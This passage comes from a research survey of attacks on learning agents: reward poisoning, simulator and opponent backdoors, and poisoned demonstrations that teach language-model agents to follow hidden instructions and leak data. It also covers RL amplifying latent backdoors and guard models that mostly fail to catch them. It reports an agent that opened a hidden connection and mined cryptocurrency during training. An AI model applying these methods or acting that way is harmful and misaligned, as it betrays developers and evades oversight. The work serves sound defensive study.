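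The conditions also suggest designing rewards with large gaps between good and bad actions as a defence. If the reward for the good action were 10 instead of 1, every threshold in the example would be ten times higher. This helps only if the attacker's limit stays the same, and a company that multiplies its users' ratings by ten also multiplies the fake ones. The first condition is also hard to meet, because a single state with two actions of nearly equal value removes the guarantee, even though a learner that confuses them loses little reward.

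### Leading a learner where it would not go

The advantage of watching the learner's value table comes from states the learner rarely visits. The main example in Zhang and colleagues' paper is a row of four states with a goal at the right-hand end. The learner starts next to the goal. It loses 0.1 for each move and gains 1 for reaching the goal, so the best policy is to move right. The attacker wants the learner to move right everywhere except in the leftmost state, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

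A learner that has learned to move right almost never sees the leftmost state. If it explores 10% of the time, it moves left with a probability of 5% per step and needs about 8,000 steps on average to reach that state. Each additional state multiplies this number by about 19, so with twelve states, including the goal, the learner would need about 7 trillion steps.

A non-adaptive attacker can do little about this. The target policy is to move right in the middle states, so the attacker's false rewards must make moving right attractive there, and those same rewards keep the learner away from the far end.

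The *Fast Adaptive Attack* of Zhang and colleagues changes what it teaches as the learner progresses. It begins with the target state farthest from the start and temporarily teaches the learner to head there. Once the learner has arrived and learned to walk into the wall, the attack turns to the next state and teaches the learner to move right there. It follows this order because a learner that had already learned to move right in the second state from the left could no longer be led past it.

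An attacker who can see the table can calculate how much to change the reward to reverse a preference in one update. In the example with values of 10 and 9, the good action's estimate must fall by just over 1. The update multiplies any change in the reward by the learning rate α, so the attacker must lower the reward by just over 1.1 if α is 0.9, and by just over 10 if α is 0.1.

For *S* states, *A* actions, episodes of at most *H* steps and *k* target states, the attacker's expected cost is at most

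*kSAH*/(1 − ε) + (*A*/(1 − ε)) × (*A*/ε)^*k* × *D*.

*D* is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the learner heads for its destination as directly as its exploration allows. In grid-like environments, *D* grows at most with the square of *S*. The whole bound is then polynomial in *S* under three further conditions:

- Episodes are not much longer than the number of states.
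- Δ is large enough for every change the attack calls for.
- The number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of *S*.

The last condition is the most restrictive. With two actions and 10% exploration, each extra target state multiplies the second term by 20.

The corresponding theorem for the non-adaptive attack gives an exponential upper bound, which does not by itself prove that the attack is slow. The evidence that it is slow comes from the waiting times in the chain and from experiments.

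Seeing the table may also matter less than this comparison suggests. An attacker that knows the learner's initial table and learning rates, and that sees every step, can calculate the current table without seeing it. The non-adaptive attacker cannot change its behaviour over time. An attacker that saw only the learner's moves could reward leftward moves until the learner reached the wall, then switch to the target policy, and would probably avoid the exponential wait too.

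### The chain experiments

According to the theory, an attack on the five-state chain must fail when Δ is below 0.0069, and a non-adaptive attack must succeed when Δ is above 0.132. Zhang and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times, for 100,000 steps per run. The non-adaptive attack from the theorem, with Δ = 0.2, took an average of 9,430 steps, while the Fast Adaptive Attack, with Δ = 1, took 30.4. Refining the Fast Adaptive Attack with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the average to 13.

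These figures come from different values of Δ, but the larger Δ explains little of the difference. The best non-adaptive attacks TD3 found improved only slightly as Δ rose. The adaptive attacks depended on Δ much more, and at Δ = 0.1 they were no better than the non-adaptive ones. Watching the learner therefore helped only when the attacker could also make large changes. A change of 1 is ten times the penalty for a move and equal to the reward at the goal. All the attacks also worked at Δ = 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.132, so it is not exact here either.

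In a second test, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the chain from 3 to 12 states and set Δ = 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack grew roughly exponentially with the length. The cost of the adaptive attacks grew only linearly, which is better than the theorem guarantees.

The learner in these experiments was unusually easy to redirect because its constant learning rate of 0.9 made each update almost replace the old estimate. With a lower rate, the attacker would have to make larger changes or wait for more visits to the same state. The theorem about how far the estimates can drift also does not cover constant learning rates.

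Even with full access to the table, TD3 did not achieve all the target actions in any of four tests when it had to find an attack from scratch, probably because it did not discover how to lead the learner to rarely visited states. Starting TD3 from the Fast Adaptive Attack solved this problem. In a 10 × 10 grid, for one of two target policies, the combination succeeded in about 500 steps, half as many as the Fast Adaptive Attack needed alone.

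Zhang and colleagues also attacked DQN, the neural network version of Q-learning, after it had learned to balance a pole on a cart, aiming to make it perform as badly as possible. They froze all but the last layer of the learner's network to keep the attacker's task manageable. Using TD3, they found an attack that worked much faster than subtracting 1.1 from every reward, though that is a weak comparison.

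### Attacks that do not watch the learner

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm or internal values. The attacker designs a false reward function under which the target policy is best by a fixed margin. Such a function always exists if the changes to the reward can be any size. The attack then works on any learner with sublinear regret. The learner loses reward in the false environment whenever it departs from the target policy, so it departs in a shrinking share of steps.

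In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the attacker could lower the good action's reward to −0.1 and leave the bad action's alone. A learner whose regret after *T* steps is √*T* then takes the good action about √*T*/0.1 times, which is 1,000 times in the first 10,000 steps and 10,000 times in the first million. The attacker changes a reward by 1.1 only when the learner takes the good action, so the average change per step shrinks towards zero. Lowering the good action's reward by 0.55 and raising the bad action's by 0.55 would also work, but the attacker would have to make these smaller changes at every step.

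Simulations with four states and a standard learner called UCRL showed the same contrast. Attacks that left the target actions' rewards unchanged eventually had to alter almost no rewards, while attacks that minimised the size of the changes had to keep altering rewards at a steady rate. Learning faster makes the learner more vulnerable here, because it settles on the attacker's policy sooner.

The same mathematics describes a helpful teacher who uses rewards to speed up learning. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (2020) calculates how many steps it takes to teach a Q-learner a policy, for four teachers with different degrees of control over what the learner experiences.

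Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the environment and sees only states, actions and rewards, much like a seller who posts fake purchases on a shopping site without knowing how the site ranks products. Their attack, U2, needs a series of learners that face the same task one after another. For the early learners, it replaces every reward with 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss. No action is then better than any other, but a learner has to try them all thoroughly to find that out, which reveals the whole environment to the attacker.

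U2 then calculates reward changes that would work in every environment consistent with these data and uses them on the remaining learners. With enough learners, the guaranteed limit on its average cost comes close to the one for the 2020 attack. The attacker can choose how close, but a smaller gap requires using more learners for exploration.

These results show that an attacker can often succeed without seeing the learner's values, but they do not cover the cases where seeing them helps most. Both papers assume that the learner keeps reaching every state whatever policy it follows, which excludes the chain. They also assume that the learner explores efficiently, while the Q-learner in the chain depends on lucky runs of random moves. U2 performs nearly as well as an attack that also ignores the learner's values, but this result does not show how U2 would compare with the Fast Adaptive Attack.

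Even seeing the learner's latest choice can make a difference in bandit problems. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) contrasts an attacker who sees which arm the learner pulls with one who must prepare a change for every arm beforehand. Earlier researchers had found a randomised learner that withstands the second kind of attacker.

In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) designed learners to withstand an attacker who sees their choices. If the learner knows that the attacker's changes to the rewards add up to at most *C*, its regret with *K* arms over *T* rounds is at most of order (*K*/*g*) log *T* + *KC*, where *g* is the gap between the two best arms. They conclude that there is an intrinsic separation between this setting and the one where the attacker can't see the choice. Like the opponents in the box game, an attacker gains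 from seeing the result of the learner's random draw.

### When poisoning is cheap

An attack can be possible but require too much change to the rewards to be worthwhile. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for when small changes are enough in *linear* decision processes. In these processes, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of a list of features. In the paper, a process is attackable if an attacker can make any learner with sublinear regret follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

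The test is whether one set of false reward weights can make the target action better than every alternative in every state the target policy visits, without changing the target actions' rewards. The largest margin such weights can achieve is ε*, and the process is attackable if and only if ε* is positive. Finding ε* is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software solves efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

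Shared features can protect a learner from some attacks. Suppose a learner chooses among doses of 0, 1 and 2 and assumes that the reward changes in a straight line with the dose. False rewards can't make a dose of 1 look strictly best, because a sloping line is highest at one end and a flat line makes all three doses tie. An attacker who wants the learner to choose 0 or 2 only needs false rewards that make the line slope up toward that dose.

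A table with a separate entry for each action has no such protection. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, however, an attacker who wants to keep the total change to the rewards small must lower the good action's reward by more than 1, because raising the bad action's reward would mean changing it again and again. The limit of 0.5 applies only to an attacker who is willing to change rewards at every step. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also use their own framework to derive Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold for tables with a cap on each change.

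The proof shows that low-budget attacks fail against one standard learner, LSVI-UCB, when ε* is zero or negative. Other learners might still be vulnerable.

The attack that follows from the test requires knowing the environment but not the learner's value estimates. Its total cost grows with the learner's regret, which is of order √*T* for a good learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attack that has to estimate the environment as it goes. Under additional assumptions, its total cost grows at most with *T*^(3/4). Ignoring constant factors, that bound is 1,000 after 10,000 episodes, compared with 100 for the first attack. Not knowing the environment can therefore raise the total cost considerably, although the cost per episode still becomes small in the long run.

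To test the theory on less tidy problems, the researchers trained linear approximations of three control tasks: making a two-legged robot run, driving a car up a hill and balancing a pendulum. For each task, they collected 100 approximations that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust. Depending on the task, the attacker steered the learner to the target policy in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable approximations and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

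The same task could be vulnerable under one approximation and robust under another, so the test result holds only for the learner's representation of the task. The researchers also compared the weights of two neural networks to judge whether the learner had adopted the target policy. Networks with different weights can behave alike, so this measure may miss some successful attacks.

### Learners that adapt without changing their weights

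Some recent learners do not update any parameters after deployment. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, infers what to do next from the record of its past actions and rewards. This is called *in-context reinforcement learning*. An attacker can poison such a learner after training by putting false rewards into that record.

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) trained a transformer together with attackers that learned to mislead it. They call an attacker "adaptive" if it sees the learner's past interactions, including the true rewards. Such an attacker does not see the learner's weights, so in this report's terms it is still an ordinary environment. Their non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to each arm's reward.

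The tests used bandits with five arms and 500 steps, and the attacker could change the reward in 10% or 40% of steps. The table gives the total regret, which would be about 167 for choosing arms at random. The attackers in the top row learned to mislead Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, while those in the other rows learned to mislead the defended transformers.

| Learner | Non-adaptive, 10% of steps | Adaptive, 10% of steps | Non-adaptive, 40% of steps | Adaptive, 40% of steps |
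|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 27.4 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| Transformer without defence | 22.2 | 60.2 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers | 14.1 | 44.6 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Transformer trained against adaptive attackers | 19.6 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Access to the record helped most when the attacker could act on few steps. At 10% of steps, Thompson sampling's regret was more than three times as high under the adaptive attacker as under the non-adaptive one. At 40%, the difference was within the margin of error, since the fixed changes already did most of the possible damage. The chain experiments showed the reverse pattern, with the adaptive attacker needing large changes to gain an advantage, but they limited the size of each change, whereas the main limit here is how often the attacker can act. The extra regret may not come entirely from access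 to the record, because the adaptive attacker was also a transformer, while the non-adaptive one had only five numbers to adjust.

A defence that worked against non-adaptive attackers gave little protection against attackers that adapted to the learner. With 40% of steps poisoned, the transformer trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 22.8 against them and 88.1 against adaptive ones. Training against adaptive attackers gave a regret of 38.0 against non-adaptive attackers and 37.1 against adaptive ones, but it raised the average regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3. Sasnauskas and colleagues recommend choosing the training attackers to match the expected threat. On these figures, if an attack is certain, training against adaptive attackers gives lower average regret when the chance of an adaptive attacker is above about 23%.

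## What can an untrusted simulator or training partner teach an agent?

The supplier of a simulator can plant a *backdoor* in an agent, which is a behaviour that the agent learns in training and shows only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. Without the trigger the agent does its job normally, so ordinary performance tests don't reveal the backdoor. Unlike the attackers in reward poisoning, the supplier often can't change the rewards, because many developers compute them in their own code. But the supplier still controls most of what the agent experiences in training, which is enough to teach it the hidden behaviour.

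### Why a supplier might be the attacker

Robotics developers train agents in simulation because it is cheaper and safer than using real machines. Many use simulators that other people wrote, or rent computers from a cloud service. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, call simulators a security blind spot, since a malicious developer could release one that works well and also teaches the agent a backdoor. In games with several players, developers also download trained agents as practice opponents for their own. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) studies an attacker who supplies such an opponent.

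A single release can reach many developers, and nobody watches most of the training. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, an agent took 15 million steps to learn the Atari game Breakout. A simulator that showed the trigger in 0.3% of those steps would show it 45,000 times, but a developer who inspected 100 random steps would have a 74% chance of never seeing it.

Researchers judge these attacks by two measures. The *success rate* is how often the agent takes the attacker's target action when the trigger is present. *Stealth* is how closely the agent's performance without the trigger matches that of a cleanly trained agent.

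### Inner loop and outer loop

In deep reinforcement learning, the agent interacts with its environment in an inner loop, and an outer loop updates its policy from stored experience. According to *UNIDOOR* (2025), an inner-loop attacker sits between the agent and the environment and alters each step as it happens, while an outer-loop attacker edits stored experience in batches.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) introduced the distinction between inner-loop and outer-loop attackers. An inner-loop attacker has to decide whether to interfere before it knows how the episode will turn out. An outer-loop attacker can base its changes on the completed episode, but it needs access to the training machine's memory.

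| Attack | Loop | What the attacker reads | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice opponent | Inner | The game, as a player sees it | Only its own moves |
| Daze (malicious simulator) | Inner | The actions sent to the simulator and the simulated states | Observations, and which actions take effect |
| TrojDRL | Inner | Observations, actions and rewards | Observations and rewards, optionally actions |
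| SleeperNets | Outer | Completed episodes | Stored observations and rewards |
| Q-Incept | Outer | Completed episodes | Stored observations, actions and rewards |

TrojDRL, a 2019 attack, adds the trigger to an observation and then replaces the reward with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it doesn't. These fixed rewards can be too small to teach the agent the target action. Suppose the target action drives a car off the road, and future rewards total 10 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it leaves. Without discounting, the agent gets 1 for driving off the road and −1 + 10 = 9 for staying on it, so it learns to stay on the road even when the trigger is present.

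A larger bonus would solve this case but can cause others. Rathbun and colleagues construct one task where the agent takes a slower route to collect more bonuses, and another where it ignores the trigger however large the bonus is. Their own attack cancels the future instead. In a triggered state, the agent receives

reward = (1 for the target action, otherwise 0) − γ × *V*(next state),

where γ is the discount factor and *V* is the value of the next state under the learner's current policy. When the learner evaluates an action, it adds γ × *V*(next state) to the reward, so the two terms cancel and only the 1 or 0 remains. In the car example, obeying is now worth 1 and ignoring the trigger is worth 0. A further correction to the reward just before the trigger keeps the values of ordinary states unchanged.

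This reward takes the learner's policy as an input, so the altered environment is agent-aware in the strict sense. In practice the attacker doesn't see *V* and estimates it from the rest of the completed episode, which is why SleeperNets works in the outer loop. SleeperNets had a success rate of 100% in all six test environments, including driving, stock trading and Atari games. A version of TrojDRL that did not change the agent's actions had success rates between 57% and 99.8%.

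SleeperNets' altered rewards can become very large, and a developer who scans for outliers might notice them. Q-Incept, the attack in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), keeps rewards within the task's normal range. It also rewrites the recorded actions after the episode ends, so the learner trains on actions it never took.

### A simulator that never sees the rewards

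Common robotics simulators receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own code then works out the reward. Rathbun and colleagues designed Daze for an attacker who controls only such a simulator. It relies on the fact that in almost any useful task, acting at random is a bad idea. The simulator changes the decision process in three ways:

- In ordinary states it behaves normally, except that it occasionally adds the trigger to an observation.
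- If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator shows it the same state without the trigger, and the agent carries on as if nothing had happened.
- If the agent does anything else, it enters a "dazed" state. For several steps the simulator ignores the agent's choices and executes random actions, while marking the observations so that the learner can recognise the condition.

The developer's own reward function then provides the punishment, because it correctly gives low rewards for random behaviour. If an agent normally earns 1 per step and random actions earn 0.2, the agent loses 6.4 in reward when it is dazed for eight steps. It loses nothing by taking the target action, so it learns to take it.

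The formal assumption is that random choice is never part of an optimal policy. This holds in the box game if the reward is in box B 60% of the time. A random choice then earns 0.5 on average and the best policy earns 0.6, so forcing the agent to choose at random lowers its expected reward by 0.1 per round. The assumption fails against an opponent that reads the policy, because a coin toss is already the best the agent can do and forcing one is no punishment. Rathbun and colleagues expect few practical tasks to resemble this second case. They also argue that the attack can tolerate some states where random actions do no harm, as long as the agent may later reach states where they do.

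Under this assumption, any policy that is optimal in the altered process provably takes the target action whenever it sees the trigger, and is also optimal in the original task. An agent that learns such a policy therefore gives the attacker both success and stealth. The two theorems that establish this don't guarantee that a particular learner will find an optimal policy.

The process in the proof needs the agent's policy because, after the target action, the environment should move as the agent would have moved from the untriggered state. The working simulator avoids needing the policy by showing the agent that state and letting it choose an action. The simulator uses only the agent's actions, so it is an ordinary environment by the definition of agent-awareness, even though it is hostile.

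### Daze in simulation and on robots

The table shows average results over five training runs. In the first five tasks, the action is a set of continuous numbers, such as motor commands, and an attack counts as successful if every number is within 0.2 of the target. The last two tasks are Atari games.

| Task, in simulation | Success of Daze | Success of TrojDRL | Success of SleeperNets | Return without trigger: Daze / clean agent |
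|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 / 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 / 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 / −5.4 |
| Robot at an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 / 238 |
| Robot waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 / 441 |
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% | 18,052 / 17,322 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100.0% | 466 / 477 |

Daze did far better than the older attacks in the three standard control tasks (the first three rows). But those attacks were built for choices among a few discrete actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. In the Atari games, where no adaptation was needed, the outer-loop attacks did slightly better than Daze. Daze also interfered more often than its trigger rate suggests. In Half Cheetah, it showed the trigger in 1% of steps and dazed the agent in another 2%. Raising the trigger rate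 for the other attacks didn't improve their overall results.

The three standard control tasks used an artificial marker in the observation for both triggered and dazed states. They show that an agent can learn the lesson, but they are a poor test of whether a developer would notice the marker. The robot tasks were more realistic because their triggers appeared in camera images.

The attack succeeded much more often when the punishment was longer. In Hopper, with the trigger in 1% of steps, the success rate rose from 40% at the mildest setting to 92% at eight times that strength and 96% at sixteen times. The attack also worked on agents that learned with TD3 and DQN, although its success rate against DQN in Breakout was only 74% at a trigger rate of 0.3% and higher at 1%.

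Rathbun and colleagues then transferred two poisoned policies to physical robots with depth cameras. One robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another, and the other had to carry a ball to a table. Both did their jobs when the trigger was absent. When it was present, the first accelerated into the robot it was supposed to avoid, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. According to the researchers, no one had shown a reinforcement learning backdoor working on real robots before.

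The hardware evidence consists of videos and speed recordings from a few runs, so there is no success rate to compare with the simulated 92% and 93%. The researchers also built the real rooms to match the simulated ones closely. A backdoor can still work after the move from simulation to hardware, but how reliably it would do so in a messier setting is unknown.

### A practice opponent that only plays the game

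A downloaded opponent has much less control than a simulator. It can only make legal moves, so it can't edit what the learner sees or replace the learner's actions. In a competitive game, however, those moves help determine the learner's reward. An opponent could give a signal through its play and then play badly whenever the learner responds as the attacker wants, so that the learner earns a genuine reward for that response.

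*Fox in the Henhouse* reports that an attack of this kind, which corrupted 3% of the learner's experience, made more than 90% of triggered actions succeed and cut the learner's return by 80%. The 90% is a peak, so it doesn't show the attack's usual success rate.

To use the backdoor, the attacker has to expose the deployed agent to the signal. This is easy in an online game that anyone can join, but harder if the agent interacts only with known parties.

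### Did earlier research assume too much access?

Both papers argue that earlier attacks depended on unrealistic access to the victim. Vyas, Caron and colleagues similarly object in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* that existing research on these backdoors requires full access to the training pipeline. The criticism also applies to SleeperNets, which is the critics' own work and assumes an attacker who has broken into the training machine.

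The new attacks plant a backdoor without this access, which is a good reason to take the threat from suppliers seriously. But some attackers could still plausibly have it. A malicious cloud provider, which Rathbun and colleagues include among the possible attackers, runs the training machine and could read and edit its memory, as could an insider with the right permissions.

Unlike its predecessors, Daze works without control over the agent's rewards, but it must replace the agent's actions with random ones. In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues had described control over actions as a stronger requirement than control over observations and rewards, and as easier to detect. Whether Daze needs less access than its predecessors depends on the victim's set-up. The practice opponent more plausibly needs less, because any player in the game has the same powers.

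### A false world chosen before training

An attacker can also make every decision before the learner takes its first step. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Lu, Lai and Xu (2025) note that if an attack always replaces the true dynamics with the same false ones, a victim who knows the replacement rule can reverse it. To prevent this, their attacker chooses the false dynamics at random, with probabilities that depend on the true ones, and keeps them throughout training.

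In one example, a country initially thinks its opponent is 50% likely to have strong air defences and sends drones to find out. The opponent tosses a coin to decide whether to show the drones strong defences, borrowing equipment if necessary. Whatever the drones encounter, the probability of strong defences remains 50%.

Write *X* for the true dynamics and *Y* for the dynamics the learner sees. The attacker minimises the *mutual information* between *X* and *Y*, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, subject to a limit on the expected cost of the deception. Suppose that each possible *X* has its own best policy and that any other policy is worse by more than ε. Then

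expected shortfall ≥ ε × *P*_e,

where *P*_e is the probability that the best possible guess of *X* from *Y* is wrong. In the drone example *P*_e is ½, so the expected shortfall is at least ε/2. This holds even if the victim knows the attacker's probabilities and uses the best defence available.

The attack that Lu and colleagues call "invincible" prevents the learner from finding out the truth but, unlike a backdoor, doesn't let the attacker choose a particular action for it later. The bound concerns a policy the victim settles on before facing the real environment. An agent that keeps learning after deployment could discover the true dynamics from its own results.

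This attacker ignores the learner, so the learner gains nothing by hiding its weights or random draws. By contrast, Daze reacts to each action, and SleeperNets adjusts its false rewards based on estimates of the learner's current values.

### Demonstrations from a poisoned environment

Language-model agents often learn from recordings. A developer records a strong model, the *teacher*, using websites or software tools, then trains a cheaper *student* model to imitate it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways to plant a backdoor in this process. The attacker can supply poisoned recordings, release a base model that already has a backdoor, or tamper with the environment in which the teacher works.

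The third, environment poisoning, requires no access to the dataset. The attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher uses and hides instructions in it. If the teacher follows them, for example by sending private data to an outside server, the recording shows a seemingly competent agent doing so. The student never interacts with the environment during training, but learning from the recording makes it much more likely to obey the same instructions when it later encounters them.

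Boisvert and colleagues tested this on τ-Bench, which simulates customer service with software tools, and WebArena, which tests web browsing:

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 200 of 4,000 | 1,242 of about 54,000 |
| Attack success before training on them | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success afterwards | 100% | 92% |
| Task success before training on them | 23% | 0.6% |
| Task success afterwards | 44% | 16% |

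The student already fell for the hidden instructions occasionally before training, and afterward it fell for them almost every time. It also became much better at its real tasks during training, so a developer who looked only at task performance would have had good reason to deploy it.

When the attacker supplied the recordings directly, the attack's success rate jumped once the number of poisoned examples passed a threshold. On τ-Bench, with about 4,000 examples in total, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 gave the attack a success rate of 1%, but 100 raised it to 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack's success rate was 47% on a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100% on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

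The harmful action also has to leave the agent able to finish its task. In a WebArena test where the trigger sent the agent to the attacker's website instead of making it leak data, the attack succeeded in 69% of tasks, but the agent completed only 5% of its real tasks. Leaking data takes one extra step, after which the agent can continue its task, but going to another site tends to make it fail.

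### When honest rewards strengthen a backdoor

Many developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning, but on τ-Bench this didn't remove the backdoor. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised task success from 35% to 45% and left the attack's success rate at 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, so the reward never depended on how the agent responded to it.

Reinforcement learning can also make a backdoor stronger. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) added poisoned examples to an early stage of training so that two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, slightly tended to forward questions to an outside server. Before reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. Afterwards, the rate was 40% to 98% on the kind of tasks used in training and 13% to 30% on unfamiliar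 ones. The attacker had no access to the reinforcement learning data, the rewards or the training code.

The attacker's server returns correct answers, so models that use it score higher. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model gives four answers and only the one that consulted the server is right. The average score is 0.25, so that answer is 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. The update makes the model more likely to consult the server in later groups.

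For Qwen3-8B, the share of training answers that used the server stayed at zero for the first 144 steps, then rose to nearly 100% by step 300. A safety check before reinforcement learning or early in it would probably have found nothing. But when Lai and colleagues repeated the procedure with a lower share of poisoned examples, 600 steps of training failed to amplify the behaviour.

Each request contains the full question and any background instructions, so an outside server that starts with no information about the learner receives material from inside the training run. It could also track the progress of training by counting requests.

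The server can influence the learner as well. During Qwen3-8B's training, the server added a product recommendation to its answers. The model copied the recommendation along with the correct answer, and the reward reinforced both. The share of the model's replies to related questions that mentioned the brand rose from 7% to 68%, even though it no longer needed to contact the server to mention it. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised the recommendation as advertising and refused to copy it, but still forwarded the questions.

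The experiments gave the attacker an important advantage. Because the datasets were public, the server held the correct answer to every training and test question. For private tasks, where a leak would matter more, the server would need a model that outperforms the learner. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may not exist if the learner is itself at the frontier.

The two studies of language models are consistent if we consider how the hidden behaviour affects the reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens a behaviour that raises the reward and should suppress one that lowers it. A behaviour that never appears in training, like the triggered leak on τ-Bench, can survive unchanged.

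### How the defences did

| Defence | Attack it was meant to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on clean examples | Base model with a backdoor | Success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena |
| Guard models that screen recordings | Poisoned environment | The best caught 69% on WebArena and 21% on τ-Bench |
| Guard models that watch the deployed agent | Poisoned environment | No effect on τ-Bench; at best a fall from 92% to 85% on WebArena |
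| Detector based on changes in the weights | Base model with a backdoor | Flagged every attack, but also 97% to 100% of harmless tasks |
| Guard model that checks for harmful content | Forwarding to a server | Flagged 13 of 409 answers, none of which was a forwarded question |
| Language model that audits transcripts | Forwarding to a server | One of its 22 alarms was correct |

Screening looks more promising on WebArena than on τ-Bench. On WebArena, the guard model caught 69% of the poisoned recordings and raised no false alarms, so a developer could use it without discarding clean data. Boisvert and colleagues point out that more than 370 poisoned recordings would remain, compared with the 225 at which a direct attack first had any effect. But the direct attack needed about 450 to become reliable, and nobody trained a student on the filtered data, so it is unclear how much of the backdoor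 would be left. On τ-Bench, the best screen would leave 158 poisoned recordings, well above the 100 that were enough in the direct attack, and it wrongly flagged half of the clean data.

A typical backdoor may also be less durable than the failure of further clean training suggests, because the base models in that test had learned from data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than the attacks needed.

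No existing defence applies directly to Daze. Methods that look for a trigger usually need clean data for comparison, and a developer whose only simulator is malicious has none. The dazed steps could also pass for a normal feature, because adding random disturbances is a standard way to make simulated training more robust. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can inspect, but warn that inspection can miss things. The SleeperNets paper suggested isolating the training machine, which would make outer-loop attacks harder but wouldn't help against a simulator the developer installed on purpose.

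The forwarding attack has a simpler weakness, because it works only if the model can reach the attacker's server during training. Blocking unknown network destinations would stop it, and a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably notice it. Lai and colleagues cite a case in which a cloud service's firewall caught a problem that the training monitors had missed. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency.

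## What can an opponent gain from knowing how the learner updates?

An opponent can influence a learner's future behavior by choosing ordinary, legal moves for their effect on the learner's next updates, without falsifying rewards or planting a backdoor. It has to know how the learner updates, but it often doesn't need to see the learner's weights. How much it gains depends on the learner's algorithm and on the game, and in some games both sides gain.

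### Ten thousand rounds with two boxes

Suppose the box game lasts 10,000 rounds against a foe. The learner always finds out where the reward was, since an empty box means it was in the other one. A natural rule, called *Follow the Leader*, is to open whichever box has held the reward more often so far. Hartline (2026) points out in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that this rule is optimal when the payoffs come from fixed odds. But the rule is not random, so a foe that knows the rule can predict each choice and put the reward in the other box, leaving the learner with a total of 0.

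The *Hedge* algorithm, also called exponential weights or multiplicative weights, uses the same record less rigidly. It gives each box the weight

e^(−η × number of times the box was empty)

and opens a box at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The learning rate η sets how strongly the record counts. At η = 0 Hedge flips a fair coin, and as η grows it approaches Follow the Leader. With η = 0.0235, a box that has held the reward 100 times more often than the other has a 91% chance of being the one the learner opens.

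De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, derive Hedge's guarantee. For two boxes, the argument amounts to following the sum of the weights, *W*:

1. At the start both weights are 1, so *W* = 2.
2. Let *h* be the probability that the learner opens the empty box in a given round. The empty box then has a share *h* of the total weight, and its weight shrinks by the factor e^(−η). The round therefore multiplies *W* by 1 − *h* + *h*e^(−η), which is at most e^(−η*h* + η²/8) by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding.
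3. After *T* rounds, *W* is at most 2 × e^(−η*H* + η²*T*/8), where *H* is the sum of the *h*'s, the expected number of times the learner opened an empty box.
4. *W* is also at least as large as the weight of the better box, e^(−η*L*), where *L* is the number of times that box was empty.

Putting the last two steps together and taking logarithms gives

*H* − *L* ≤ (ln 2)/η + η*T*/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln 2/*T*), where it equals √(*T* ln 2/2). For 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.0235 and the right-hand side is about 58.9. The better box was empty at most 5,000 times, so in expectation the learner opens an empty box at most 5,058.9 times and earns at least 4,941. With *K* options instead of two, ln *K* replaces ln 2.

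Each step holds wherever the opponent puts the reward, so the guarantee holds even if the opponent sees the weights. The second step requires the opponent to choose without seeing the current draw. An opponent that sees only the weights and always puts the reward in the box with the lower weight limits Hedge to about 4,971.

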